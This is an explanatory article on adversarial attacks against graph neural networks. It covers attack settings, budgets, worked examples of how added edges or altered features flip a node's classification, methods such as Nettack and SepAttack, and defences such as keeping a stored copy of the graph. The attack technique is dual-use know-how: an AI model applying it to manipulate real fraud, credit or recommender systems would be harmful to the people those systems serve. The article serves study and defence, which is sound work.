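# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks: node classification, recommender systems, and the difference between known graphs and unseen nodes

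## Graph neural networks, the two learning settings and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as citations between papers, friendships between people or payments between accounts. It computes an output for each member of the network, such as a category or a risk score, from the attributes of that member and of the members linked to it. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls GNNs the default model for data with relational structure, with mature uses in recommendation, molecular modelling, traffic forecasting and power systems.

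An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's data that makes its output wrong. An attack on an image classifier usually alters the picture being classified. Graphs give an attacker more options because the model's output for one member depends on others. A fraudster who controls a few accounts may be able to change how the model classifies someone else's account. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of such attacks on graphs whose members have attributes, point out that people already plant false data where these models are useful, as when spammers add wrong information to social networks. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, give the example of a criminal who connects online with people who have good credit, so that a model that uses those connections will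 rate the criminal as a good credit risk.

### A citation network as a graph

Citation networks are the standard test bed. Each paper is a node, and each citation is an edge linking two nodes. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. Each paper also has features, here a list of zeros and ones showing which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. The best-known example is Cora, which *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes as 2,708 publications from seven subfields of AI. Its vocabulary has 1,433 words.

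Two matrices store this data. The feature matrix X has a row for each paper and a column for each word. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each paper, with a 1 where a citation links two papers and a 0 elsewhere. Most of this research ignores the direction of citations, so A is symmetric, and adding or removing one edge changes two entries in A.

Node classification is the task of predicting a label for each node, here the paper's topic, when only a few labels are available. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used 20 labelled papers per topic on Cora, 140 in all, or about 5% of the graph. Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the one that most attack research starts from. In its usual two-layer form it is

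Z = softmax( Â σ( Â X W1 ) W2 )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Multiplying X by Â replaces each paper's word list with a weighted sum of its own list and those of its direct neighbours. W1 is a matrix of trained weights that condenses the result into a shorter list of numbers, and σ is a non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. The second Â takes the same weighted sum of the condensed lists. W2, also trained, turns each paper's list into one score per topic, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Row v of Z holds these probabilities for paper v.

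Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. Kipf and Welling first link every node to itself, since otherwise a paper's own words would drop out of the mixing. They then scale each entry by the degrees of the two nodes, so that repeated mixing does not make the numbers blow up. For two linked nodes u and v with degrees d(u) and d(v), the entry is

Â(u,v) = 1 / √( (d(u) + 1)(d(v) + 1) )

The same expression gives a node's weight on itself, and all other entries are zero. Suppose a paper has three links. Its own words get a weight of 1/4. A neighbour with no other links gets 1/√(4 × 2), about 0.35, while a neighbouring survey article with 99 links gets 1/√(4 × 100), or 0.05.

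Because Â occurs twice, the model uses only the features of papers within two hops of the target. The first multiplication by Â mixes each neighbour's features with those of its own neighbours, and the second passes the result to the target. In general, a model with k layers uses features from up to k hops away. The mixing weights in Â also depend on degrees, so a new link at a paper two hops away slightly shifts the target's output even if the link's other end lies further out. The two-hop limit holds only while W1 and W2 stay fixed, since retraining on an altered graph can change them and thereby any prediction.

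Training adjusts W1 and W2 to raise the probability that the model gives to the correct topic of each labelled paper. It minimises the loss L = −Σ ln Z(v, c), where v runs over the labelled papers and c is the known topic of v. Using the graph makes the model much more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 56% accuracy for an ordinary two-layer network without the graph and 80% for a two-layer GCN. An attacker who can alter the links can therefore interfere with information that the model relies on heavily.

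### Known graphs and unseen nodes

Suppose a library holds 100 papers, and a librarian has labeled ten of them by topic. The library trains a GCN on all 100 word lists and all the links, then uses it to predict the topics of the other 90. This is the transductive setting, in which the nodes to be predicted are already in the graph during training, without their labels. The 90 unlabeled papers do not appear in the loss, but their words and links still affect training because they are part of X and Â, which the GCN uses at every step.

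Suppose a new paper arrives later and cites two of the 100. The library keeps the model's trained weights, adds the paper to the graph and computes its topic. This is the inductive setting, in which the model is applied to nodes that were absent from training. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) argued in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* that systems in use need this ability because they constantly encounter new Reddit posts or new YouTube users and videos. They tested it by sorting unseen Reddit posts into communities and by predicting protein functions on graphs entirely absent from training.

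GraphSAGE learns a rule for combining information from a node's neighbours, whereas many earlier methods learned a separate list of numbers for each node. It takes a random sample of the neighbours, combines their lists of numbers into one (by averaging, for instance), joins this to the node's own list and multiplies the result by a trained matrix. In the main experiments it did this twice, with samples of 25 and 10 neighbours. The rule uses only a node's features and links, so it also works for nodes added after training.

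Whether the setting is transductive or inductive depends on how someone uses a model, so labeling GCN "transductive" and GraphSAGE "inductive" is too simple. The sizes of GCN's weights W1 and W2 depend on the number of words and topics, not the number of papers, so the same weights run on a larger graph. *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) notes that GCNs can work inductively, but cautions that what they have learned may depend strongly on the training graph. Hamilton and colleagues themselves built an inductive variant of GCN.

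Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, define the two settings by the error to be minimized. In the transductive setting, this is the number of mistakes on the known, unlabelled nodes of one fixed graph. In the inductive setting, it is the expected number of mistakes on new nodes, averaged over the ways the graph might grow. Common benchmarks such as Cora come from transductive research, and attack researchers adopted them. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, a survey later extended to cover work from 2020, found few studies of node-level tasks in the inductive setting, although they consider such tasks common in practice.

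### Before or after training

The timing of an attack is a separate matter. In an evasion attack the change comes after training, and the model's parameters stay fixed. In a poisoning attack the change comes first, and the model then trains or retrains on the altered data. Sun and colleagues write both as a single problem, which in slightly simplified form is

maximise loss( f(Ĝ; θ*), y ) over the permitted graphs Ĝ, where θ* minimises loss( f(G′; θ), y )

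Here f is the model, θ its parameters (W1 and W2 in a GCN), y the true labels, Ĝ the altered graph, and G′ the graph used in training. The formula describes poisoning if G′ is the altered graph Ĝ and evasion if G′ is the original graph. Poisoning is harder to compute because evaluating a candidate change exactly would require retraining the model.

The choice of G′ leaves open whether the nodes under attack were present in training. All four combinations are possible, as the library example shows:

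| | Evasion (weights stay fixed) | Poisoning (model trains on altered data) |
|---|---|---|
| **Transductive** (known nodes) | After training, an attacker adds a citation to one of the 100 papers. The old weights now give that paper the wrong topic. | An attacker adds the citation, the library retrains on the altered collection, and the new model gets the paper wrong. |
| **Inductive** (unseen nodes) | The trained model receives a new paper whose words or citations an attacker has chosen. | An attacker alters the collection before training. The resulting model gets later arrivals wrong. |

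*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), for example, stays in the transductive setting but scores each altered graph with the old weights and again after retraining. Researchers disagree about whether the attack in the upper-left cell is realistic.

### The attacker's options

Some attackers target particular nodes, such as an account they want classified as honest, and leave the rest of the output alone. Others want to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Sun and colleagues call these integrity and availability attacks, and consider availability attacks easier to detect when the attacker poisons the training data. Much of the research on single-node attacks uses the classification margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the node, and a small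 positive margin means it nearly does.

A structure attack adds or removes edges, and a feature attack changes the attributes of nodes, for instance by inserting words into a paper. Node injection adds new nodes, with features and edges that the attacker chooses, and leaves the existing nodes and the edges between them unchanged. Node injection differs little from a structure attack mathematically, and Dai and colleagues treat adding a node as a series of edge changes. The difference matters a good deal in practice, because opening a new account is usually easier than taking over an old one.

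An attacker may also have no access to the target. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the target node from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. The attacker can change features only at attacker nodes, and every edge it adds or removes must have at least one end at an attacker node. They call the attack direct if the target is the only attacker node, and an influencer attack if the target is not among the attacker nodes. In the library, inserting words into the target paper would be a direct attack, and inserting them into a paper that it cites would be an influencer attack. With a two-layer GCN and fixed weights, such feature changes can affect the target only if they are within two hops of it.

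Knowledge is where the vocabulary gets loose. "White-box" is fairly stable and means full access to the model, including its parameters. For Ngo and colleagues, a grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but lacks the model itself, and so trains a surrogate model, a stand-in, and attacks that in the hope that the result carries over. Their black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels. Dai and colleagues define black-box attackers by the answers they can get out of the model, and they distinguish three levels:

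- the attacker can query the model and receives its predictions along with its confidence in them;
- the attacker can query it but receives only the predicted labels;
- the attacker can query it about some nodes and must then attack others without further queries.

One paper may use "black-box" for an attacker who can query the model at will, and another for an attacker who lacks the labels. It is therefore safer to check what information and access the attacker has than to rely on the term.

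Finally, the budget limits how many changes the attacker may make. Zügner and colleagues count each altered feature entry and each added or removed edge as one change, and cap the total at Δ. With a single target, they set Δ to the target's degree plus two. By count alone, that is enough to delete every link the target has and add two new ones.

When an attacker targets many nodes at once, it matters a lot whether the budget is global (one total for the whole graph) or local (a limit around each node). On Cora-ML, another citation graph, Gosch and colleagues put 5% of the edges at 798 changes, while the average node has only 5.68 links. (Zügner and colleagues count 7,981 edges in that graph, which would make 5% equal to 399. The figure of 798 fits a count that lists each edge once in each direction. Either number is far larger than the average degree.) An attacker with only a global limit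 can therefore spend it on a few nodes and replace their neighbourhoods entirely. It is then doubtful whether a changed prediction is a mistake, since a paper with entirely different citations might reasonably get a different topic.

The number of changes is also a crude measure of how noticeable an attack is. Zügner and colleagues add two conditions: the graph's degree distribution must stay nearly the same, and a word may be added to a paper only if it often appears with words already there. Dai and colleagues limit the attacker to a few edges between nodes that are already close together, reasoning that befriending a stranger with no mutual friends looks suspicious.

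### Homophily and the benchmark graphs

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to be alike, especially to share a label. Citation networks are homophilous because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. In a heterophilous graph, links often join nodes with different labels. GNNs mix a node's features with those of its neighbours, which helps most when the neighbours resemble it. Bahi reports that heterophily causes problems for GNNs in almost every field of application.

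Most of the experimental evidence on attacks comes from a handful of public graphs:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | Papers in seven subfields of AI |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | Papers in six classes |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | Papers in three classes |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | Papers; largest connected part only |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | US political blogs; largest connected part only |
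| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | Wikipedia pages on one topic |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | Wikipedia pages on one topic |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | Computer-science papers in 40 classes |

The counts for Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed come from Kipf and Welling, those for Cora-ML and PolBlogs from Zügner and colleagues, and the rest from Ngo and colleagues. Ngo and colleagues class Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed as homophilous, and Chameleon and Squirrel as heterophilous. Squirrel is also much denser than Cora, with about 42 edges per node compared with two. Ngo and colleagues note that even OGB-arXiv, the largest of the eight datasets, is small by industry standards.

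Papers may use different data under the same dataset name. Ngo and colleagues count 5,069 edges in Cora, several hundred fewer than Kipf and Welling, and 3,668 in Citeseer, over a thousand fewer. Zügner and colleagues use only the largest connected part of Citeseer, with 2,110 nodes, yet count 3,757 edges, more than Ngo and colleagues count in the whole graph, so they must have used a different version. They also sometimes write "Cora" for Cora-ML, which is a different graph. A budget of "5% of the edges on Citeseer" can therefore mean different numbers of changes in different papers, and small differences between published results deserve little weight.

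### Recommenders as graphs

A recommender system can also be represented as a graph. Its nodes are users and items, such as films or products, and an edge joins a user to an item that the user has bought, rated or clicked. The usual task is to rank the items that a user has not yet interacted with, which amounts to predicting missing edges. A fake profile, which is an account whose interactions an attacker chooses, is an injected node. Both learning settings apply here too, because a recommender may rank items for users who were in its training data or for users who signed up after training.

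## Why a few changed edges or features can flip a prediction

Suppose a model scores each node by averaging the node's own signal with its neighbours' signals, and a positive score means class A. The target has a signal of 0.2 and two neighbours with signals of 0.5 each, so its score is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4. An attacker links it to a node with a signal of −1, and the score falls to 0.05. A second such link lowers the score to −0.16, and the target changes class.

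Each new neighbour moves the average by the gap between its signal and the current average, divided by the new number of terms. For the first link, that is (−1 − 0.4)/4 = −0.35. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), a study of attacks that add nodes, derives a similar bound, in which the shift in the model's confidence depends on how much the new node's features differ from those of the existing neighbours and on how much the link changes the target's degree.

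With twenty neighbours at 0.5, the signals add up to 10.2, and the attacker needs eleven links to nodes at −1. The number of links needed grows roughly in proportion to the target's degree, which is why Zügner and colleagues tie the budget to degree. Their limit would allow 4 changes in the first case and 22 in the second, twice what the attacker needs in each.

The attacker can also leave the links alone and change a neighbour's features. If one of the two original neighbours goes from 0.5 to −1, the target's score falls to −0.1 and its prediction flips, although its own features have not changed. Deleting links would not have worked here, because the target's own 0.2 would keep its score positive even with no neighbours.

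The larger case needs eleven links only because no signal goes below −1. Without that limit, a single neighbour at −11 would be enough. In statistics, an estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad values that can push it arbitrarily far. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) applies this measure to GNNs. For a mean over n neighbours, the breakdown point is 1/(n + 1), so one bad neighbour is enough. A median tolerates more bad values. After the two added links in the first case, the five values are −1, −1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and their median, 0.2, is still positive.

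### The same sum in a graph convolutional network

To get a model that they can analyse, Zügner and colleagues drop the non-linear function σ from the two-layer GCN. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W, and the scores before the softmax are

Â² X W

XW gives each node a signal for each topic, computed from that node's words alone. The score of target t for each topic is a weighted sum of the signals from nodes within two hops, with the weights given by row t of Â². This works like the averaging example, except that it reaches two hops and the weights depend on node degrees. We can leave out the softmax because it does not change which topic scores highest.

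The attacker wants to raise the score of some wrong topic c relative to the current topic c₀. Adding word i to node u changes the gap between them by

Â²(t,u) × ( W(i,c) − W(i,c₀) )

and removing the word changes it by the same amount in the other direction. The first factor is the influence of node u on the target, and the second is how strongly the word favours c over c₀. The effects of separate word changes simply add up. For a given c, the attacker can therefore rank all the possible changes and take the best ones.

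Edge changes are harder to analyse because a new edge also changes the degrees in Â. Suppose the target and its two neighbours have two links each. A single GCN layer then gives each of the three signals a weight of 1/3, and the score is again 0.4. If the attacker links the target to an isolated node with a signal of −1, the target's weight on itself drops from 1/3 to 1/4, and its weight on each old neighbour drops from 1/3 to 1/√12, about 0.29. The new node has a weight of 1/√8, about 0.35. The score becomes 0.05 + 0.289 − 0.354 = −0.015, so one link flips the prediction, whereas plain averaging required two. If the new neighbour had ended up with 99 links, its weight would have been only 0.05 and the score 0.29. Other things being equal, the attacker does best with new neighbours that have few links.

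In a two-layer model, the attacker doesn't have to change the target's own links either. If a neighbour of the target gets a new link, the features of the node at the other end reach the target in two steps. The neighbour's degree also rises, which weakens everything else that passes through it. Zügner and colleagues show how to compute the exact new value of each entry of Â² after one edge change. The update takes constant time per entry, so their attack, Nettack, can compute the effect of each candidate edge on the linear model instead of estimating it.

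The damage also depends on the signals of the nodes that a new edge connects. For signals drawn at random, *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) relates the shift in the outputs to how the changed edges interact with the correlations between nodes' signals.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) bounds the probability that a feature change of a given size moves a GCN's output by more than a set amount. The bound multiplies the size of the change by the norms of the weight matrices (how much each layer can amplify its input) and by a total over walks through the graph. Abbahaddou concludes that feature attacks have more effect in dense graphs, since changes can spread along more walks. Degree normalisation weakens this conclusion, because if every node has the same degree, the walk total equals the number of nodes, however many links each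 node has. A high upper bound also does not prove that a model is vulnerable.

### Why the best set of edges is hard to find

In Cora, a target node has 2,707 possible links, so an attacker can choose five of them to change in about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ways. If the attacker may change any link in the graph, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose five.

The effect of one added link can also depend on another. Suppose node m has a harmless signal, node n has a strongly negative one, and both are far from the target. With the model's weights fixed, linking m to n doesn't affect the target, and linking the target to m does no harm. Adding both links lets n's signal reach the target through m.

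*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding the changes that most distort a target's two-hop neighbourhood is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The objective is also neither monotone (an extra change can undo earlier damage) nor submodular (a change can do more damage after another change than before it). The standard guarantee for picking the best change one step at a time relies on both properties. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reaches a similar result for misclassification by treating the attack as a type of knapsack problem. But these results are about finding the best possible set of changes, and an attacker only needs a set that works. In the averaging example, adding the worst available neighbour one at a time is optimal.

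The usual shortcut is to treat each link as if it could have any strength between 0 and 1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each strength, adjusts the strengths and converts them back into whole links. However, a gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in strength, while the attacker has to add or remove a whole link.

The gradient at strength zero and the actual change from adding the full link can even have opposite signs. For example, if the target above, with its score of 0.4 and GCN weights, is linked to an isolated node with a signal of 0.15, the gradient at strength zero is about +0.009, so the link should raise the score. The full link instead lowers the score to 0.392, because it raises the isolated node's own degree and so reduces that node's weight. The gradient at strength zero doesn't include this effect.

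Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the true change in loss and found that they often differed widely, sometimes in sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that flipping the edge with the most promising gradient is not guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective. The model adds further error because noise in the features that a GNN aggregates carries over into the gradients for its edges, as *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) points out.

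Even a gradient that correctly predicts the effect of each single edge flip ignores interactions between flips. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) sampled pairs of edges that share an endpoint in Cora-ML. For every node, it found several cases in which the two flips together moved the loss in the opposite direction from each flip alone. In attacks on single nodes, a gradient method beat EvA's evolutionary search when only one edge could be changed but lost to it when two or more could, as expected if interactions are a large part of the problem.

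### The separation principle

Feature changes leave Â alone, which makes an exact solution possible for the linear model. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, look for the feature change ΔX that shifts the outputs of the whole graph the most:

maximise ‖ Âᴸ ΔX W ‖₂² subject to ‖ ΔX ‖F² ≤ γ

L is the number of layers. The norm on the left is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The norm on the right is the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of all squared entries. If features are zeros and ones, each flipped word adds 1 to that sum, so γ is the number of flips. The problem is a relaxation because ΔX may also contain fractions.

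The solution for node u and feature i is

ΔX(u,i) = √γ × ( √(d(u) + 1) / S ) × w(i)

Here the constant S scales the vector of node factors to unit length. The unit vector w is the direction in feature space that W amplifies most (the top eigenvector of WWᵀ). ΔX therefore has rank one, so every node gets the same pattern of feature changes and only their size varies from node to node. The sizes depend only on the graph and the pattern only on the trained weights, hence the name "separation principle".

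The proof splits ΔX into patterns across the nodes, the eigenvectors of Â. Multiplying by Â rescales each pattern by its eigenvalue, and no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size. A pattern in which node v has the value √(d(v) + 1) keeps its full size. To check this, note that node u receives

√(d(v) + 1) / √( (d(u) + 1)(d(v) + 1) ) = 1 / √(d(u) + 1)

from each of its d(u) neighbours and from itself. The total is √(d(u) + 1), the value it had before. In a connected graph every other pattern shrinks. Spreading the budget over several patterns does not help either, because their joint effect is at most the sum of their separate effects. The whole budget therefore goes into this one pattern, and by the same reasoning into the one feature direction w. The maximum is γ times the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ. Extra layers leave the node pattern as it is and affect only w.

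Mafi and colleagues call the allocation "degree-proportional". Each node's share of the budget γ is proportional to its degree, but the size of the change grows with the square root of that share. A node with 99 links gets 25 times the share of a node with three, and five times the change.

A second version covers attacks on a single node t. The node factor becomes the influence of each attacker-controlled node on t, and the feature factor becomes the difference between W's columns for the wrong and the right topic. If features are binary, the attack makes the flips for which the product of the two factors is highest.

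### How well the attack works

On Cora this attack, SepAttack, took 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 352 milliseconds for Nettack and 154 seconds for IG-Attack, a gradient-based method. Mafi and colleagues tested all three on 40 correctly classified nodes per graph. When the attacks changed five words in the target's own list, SepAttack flipped the predictions for 23.0% of the nodes on Cora, Nettack 19.5% and IG-Attack 13.0%. On Citeseer the figures were 19.5%, 10.5% and 6.0%.

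SepAttack's advantage over Nettack here is surprising, because it ranks word changes by the same product of influence and weight difference that Zügner and colleagues had derived. The advantage may come partly from access, since Mafi and colleagues class their attack as white-box, using the target model's own weights, and Nettack as grey-box, using a surrogate's. Changing five words still failed to flip the prediction for more than three quarters of the targets.

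The experiments on whole-graph attacks compared SepAttack with PGD-40, which takes 40 gradient steps. Both attacks had a budget of 10 in the Frobenius norm, so γ = 100. The changes computed for a GCN were also applied to four other architectures, including GraphSAGE. The last column gives the accuracy these models lost as a share of the accuracy the GCN lost.

| Graph | Features | GCN accuracy before attack | Points lost to SepAttack | Points lost to PGD-40 | SepAttack's transfer to other architectures |
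|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | binary | 82.6% | 17.2 | 23.0 | 27–73% |
| Citeseer | binary | 74.6% | 12.5 | 24.1 | 20–43% |
| Cora-ML | continuous | 85.5% | 57.4 | 76.2 | 98–102% |
| Pubmed | continuous | 86.1% | 43.7 | 64.1 | 100–104% |

The node factor is the same for every model on a given graph, so transfer depends on whether the other model is also sensitive to w. Mafi and colleagues take SepAttack's near-perfect transfer on Cora-ML and Pubmed as confirmation, but PGD-40 transferred about equally well on those graphs and clearly better on the two binary graphs.

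The degree factor also matters less than the theorem might suggest. When Mafi and colleagues replaced the node factor with random numbers, SepAttack lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 1.5 points. But random numbers have mixed signs, so the changes at neighbouring nodes largely cancel when the model combines them. Giving every node an equal change in the same direction was only 3 to 10 points less effective than weighting by degree, so most of the damage comes from the shared direction.

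### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem is exact for a model without σ. Its maximum is not, in general, an upper bound on what an attacker can do to the real, non-linear GCN, although Mafi and colleagues state that it is. A counterexample is a single node with one feature x and two hidden units that compute x and −x, where the second layer adds their outputs. Without σ the two cancel, so W and the bound are both zero. When σ sets negative numbers to zero, the output is |x|, so changing x from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1.

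On Cora and Citeseer, the closed-form solution also adds fractions of a word, even though each word feature can only be 0 or 1. The tests on single targets used actual flips between 0 and 1, but the losses in the table come from fractional changes.

SepAttack's most important limitation is that it maximises the shift in the outputs, and even a large shift causes no errors if each node's correct topic still has the highest score. PGD-40 reduced the GCN's accuracy more than SepAttack did on all four citation graphs, even though PGD-40 does not solve the relaxed problem exactly. *PEANUT* (2026), which changes edges to maximise a similar shift, notes that the attack has no effect on the predicted classes if the ranking of the scores does not change. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) addresses a related problem in choosing which nodes' features to alter.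 It corrects for diminishing returns, since further damage to a node that is already misclassified adds no new error.

SepAttack beat the gradient methods by 6.5 to 11.9 points on average on three small heterophilous graphs of web pages. But for these graphs, Mafi and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of 2.2 to 2.3 for the normalised adjacency matrix, and their proof requires it to be 1. The matrix in those runs therefore cannot be the one in the theorem, so the result supports the attack as a heuristic but not the principle behind it.

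### Why high degree attracts feature attacks and resists edge attacks

SepAttack makes its largest changes at high-degree nodes, although the high-degree target in the averaging example was the hard one to flip. SepAttack changes features across the whole graph, and a change at a high-degree node spreads to many neighbors. The averaging example changes edges to flip a single target, so those changes have to outweigh what the target receives from its other neighbors.

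If a node has 99 links, all to nodes with three links each, raising its signal by 1 raises each neighbour's score by 1/√(100 × 4) = 0.05 in one GCN layer, or 4.95 across all 99. If a node's only link is to a node with three links, the same change raises that neighbour's score by 0.35 and its own by 0.5. A shift of 0.05 is negligible by itself, but SepAttack pushes every node in the same direction, so the shifts each neighbour receives through its links add up, which makes the well-connected node more useful to the attack.

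The same weight of 0.05 makes the well-connected node harder to flip when it is the target. Adding one neighbour with three links would barely move its score, so the attacker would need to add many. Zügner and colleagues found high-degree nodes slightly harder to flip even with a budget that grew with degree. The 4.95 also doesn't translate directly into errors, because a neighbour changes class only if the pushes it receives add up to more than its own margin.

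## What theory says about attacking a known graph and attacking unseen nodes

The calculations in the previous section kept the model's weights fixed while an attacker changed links or words. Zügner and colleagues argued in 2018 that this is unrealistic for a known graph. An operator normally trains a model on the graph, including any links an attacker has already altered, and then reads off the predictions. The attacker therefore needs changes that still work after training on the altered graph has adjusted W1 and W2.

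If the librarian trains the model once and records the topics of the 90 unlabelled papers, an attacker who adds a false citation a day later can't change those records. Zügner and colleagues therefore made retraining part of their main problem and treated the attack on fixed weights as a simpler variant.

The argument depends on how the operator runs the model. The library could instead train it in January and recompute all the topics every week from the current links. A false citation added in March would then change the model's input but not its weights, so it would be an evasion attack on a known node.

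### A defender who keeps the old graph

Gosch and colleagues showed in 2023 that this kind of attack has a trivial defence. The library saves a copy of the graph in January. In March it runs the model on that copy instead of on the links it receives, so any changes the attacker made in between have no effect.

To state this formally, let G be the clean graph and B(G) the set of graphs that the attacker may put in its place. L(f) is the number of mistakes that model f makes on the unlabelled nodes of G, and L_adv(f) is the largest number it makes on those nodes over all graphs in B(G). The defence turns f into a model f̃ with f̃(Ĝ) = f(G) for every altered graph Ĝ. Proposition 1 then says that, for any GNN f,

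L(f) = L(f̃) = L_adv(f̃)

The first equality holds because f and f̃ agree on the clean graph. The second holds because f̃ gives the same predictions whatever graph it receives. If the January model classifies 74 of the 90 papers correctly, the library classifies 74 correctly under every attack.

Proposition 2 concerns adversarial training, in which the defender trains on graphs that an attack has altered, in the hope of finding the weights with the lowest L_adv. This is normally a hard problem, because each choice of weights has its own worst graph. Suppose that θ* are the weights with the fewest mistakes on the clean graph, and that the attacker is free to change nothing, so that G itself belongs to B(G). Then

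L_adv(f̃ with θ*) = min L_adv(f̃) ≤ min L_adv(f)

where both minima run over all weights. The proof is short. An attacker who may leave the graph alone can always cause at least the mistakes that the model makes anyway, so L(f) ≤ L_adv(f) for all weights. No model of this type can therefore do better under attack than the best one does without an attack, and the memory model with θ* does exactly that well. Nobody can actually find θ*, since L counts mistakes on nodes whose labels are hidden. But Proposition 1 doesn't need θ* and applies to whatever model the library happens to have.

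For new nodes the quantity to minimise is different:

L_adv(f) = E[ max over Ĝ′ in B(G′) of the mistakes f makes on the new nodes ]

G′ is the graph after it has grown, and the expectation E averages over the ways it might grow. The January copy has no entry for a paper that arrives in March, so the library has to take that paper's words and citations from the graph it receives, and the attacker may already have changed them. If the paper comes with three citations and one is false, the library can't use the copy to tell which one. It could discard all three, but it would lose what the two genuine ones reveal about the paper's topic.

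Gosch and colleagues conclude that neither proposition applies to new nodes, because no information stored from the training graph determines what the new part should look like. This rules out one easy way to achieve robustness, but it doesn't show that robustness for new nodes must reduce accuracy.

A stored copy of the training graph still helps the defender a little in the inductive setting. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that the defender can use it to undo any change to a link between two training nodes. When their attack, EvA, targets unseen nodes, it therefore searches for links that involve at least one of the nodes under attack.

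### Memorising on Cora

A model can also learn to behave like the memory defence without being designed to. Gosch and colleagues re-examined the adversarial training that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019, which also used self-training. In self-training, a first model trains normally and predicts labels for all the unlabelled nodes. A second model then trains on these pseudo-labels together with the real labels. The pseudo-labels come from the clean graph and cover the nodes on which the researchers later test the model. So even while the training attack changes the links, the loss trains the second model to reproduce the first model's clean-graph prediction for each test node.

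Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and using it alone could leave the GCN less robust than normal training did. The pattern was the same for other architectures, on Citeseer, and with a weaker attack during training.

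They then trained a more flexible model, GPRGNN, against an attacker who could change as many links as the graph has. GPRGNN first runs an ordinary neural network on each node's own features, which gives a matrix H, and then mixes the results over the graph:

Z = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … )

The weights γ are also trained, whereas a GCN's mixing is fixed. If training puts nearly all the weight on γ₀, the model ignores the links and only has to memorize which pseudo-label goes with which word list.

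| Graph | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under any attack, changes equal to 100% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| Citeseer | 71.8% | 71.0% |

Gosch and colleagues used four attacks on Cora and five on each of the other graphs. One type of model lost little accuracy even when the attacker could rewrite the whole graph, which would be impossible if it relied on the links. On unseen nodes, where memorising doesn't help, the same type of model does lose accuracy under attack, though less than a GCN.

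The experiment shows that a model can pass the usual test without learning to use links robustly. It doesn't show that every defence with good transductive results has this flaw, and a method without pseudo-labels or a stored graph needs a separate check. Still, all eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs listed by Gosch and colleagues were transductive, so none had ruled out memorisation.

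### When a known graph really does change

The memory defence loses no accuracy only because the test assumes that the graph doesn't genuinely change after training. Suppose that between January and March, real new citations would correct five of the model's predictions, and an attacker's false citations would spoil three. The library that loads its January copy avoids the three errors but misses the five corrections. On a social network, where people make and drop friendships every day, an old copy would soon be out of date.

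Gosch and colleagues accept this, writing that robustness to attacks after training matters most when the existing data can change naturally, because otherwise a defender has no reason to look at the new data. Their formal definition of the inductive setting covers a graph that gains nodes, a graph whose existing nodes and links change over time, and an entirely separate graph. Memorising fails because the defender doesn't know the future clean graph, which can be true for old nodes as well as new ones. For example, an account that has existed for years but changed half its friendships last week poses the same problem as a new account.

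An evasion attack on known nodes is therefore realistic on a live network whose operator recomputes predictions between training runs. The usual benchmarks can't represent this case. Cora, for example, is a single snapshot, so the attacker makes every change after training, and a defence that rejects all changes gets a perfect score. A fair test would mix genuine later changes with false ones. OGB-arXiv is split by date, so it provides genuine new nodes.

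A stored copy also doesn't help if the attacker added false links before the copy was made. Poisoning therefore remains a threat to a known graph, and defenders need other guarantees against it. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) provides some for poisoned node features, and finds that using the links raises a model's worst-case accuracy on synthetic graphs.

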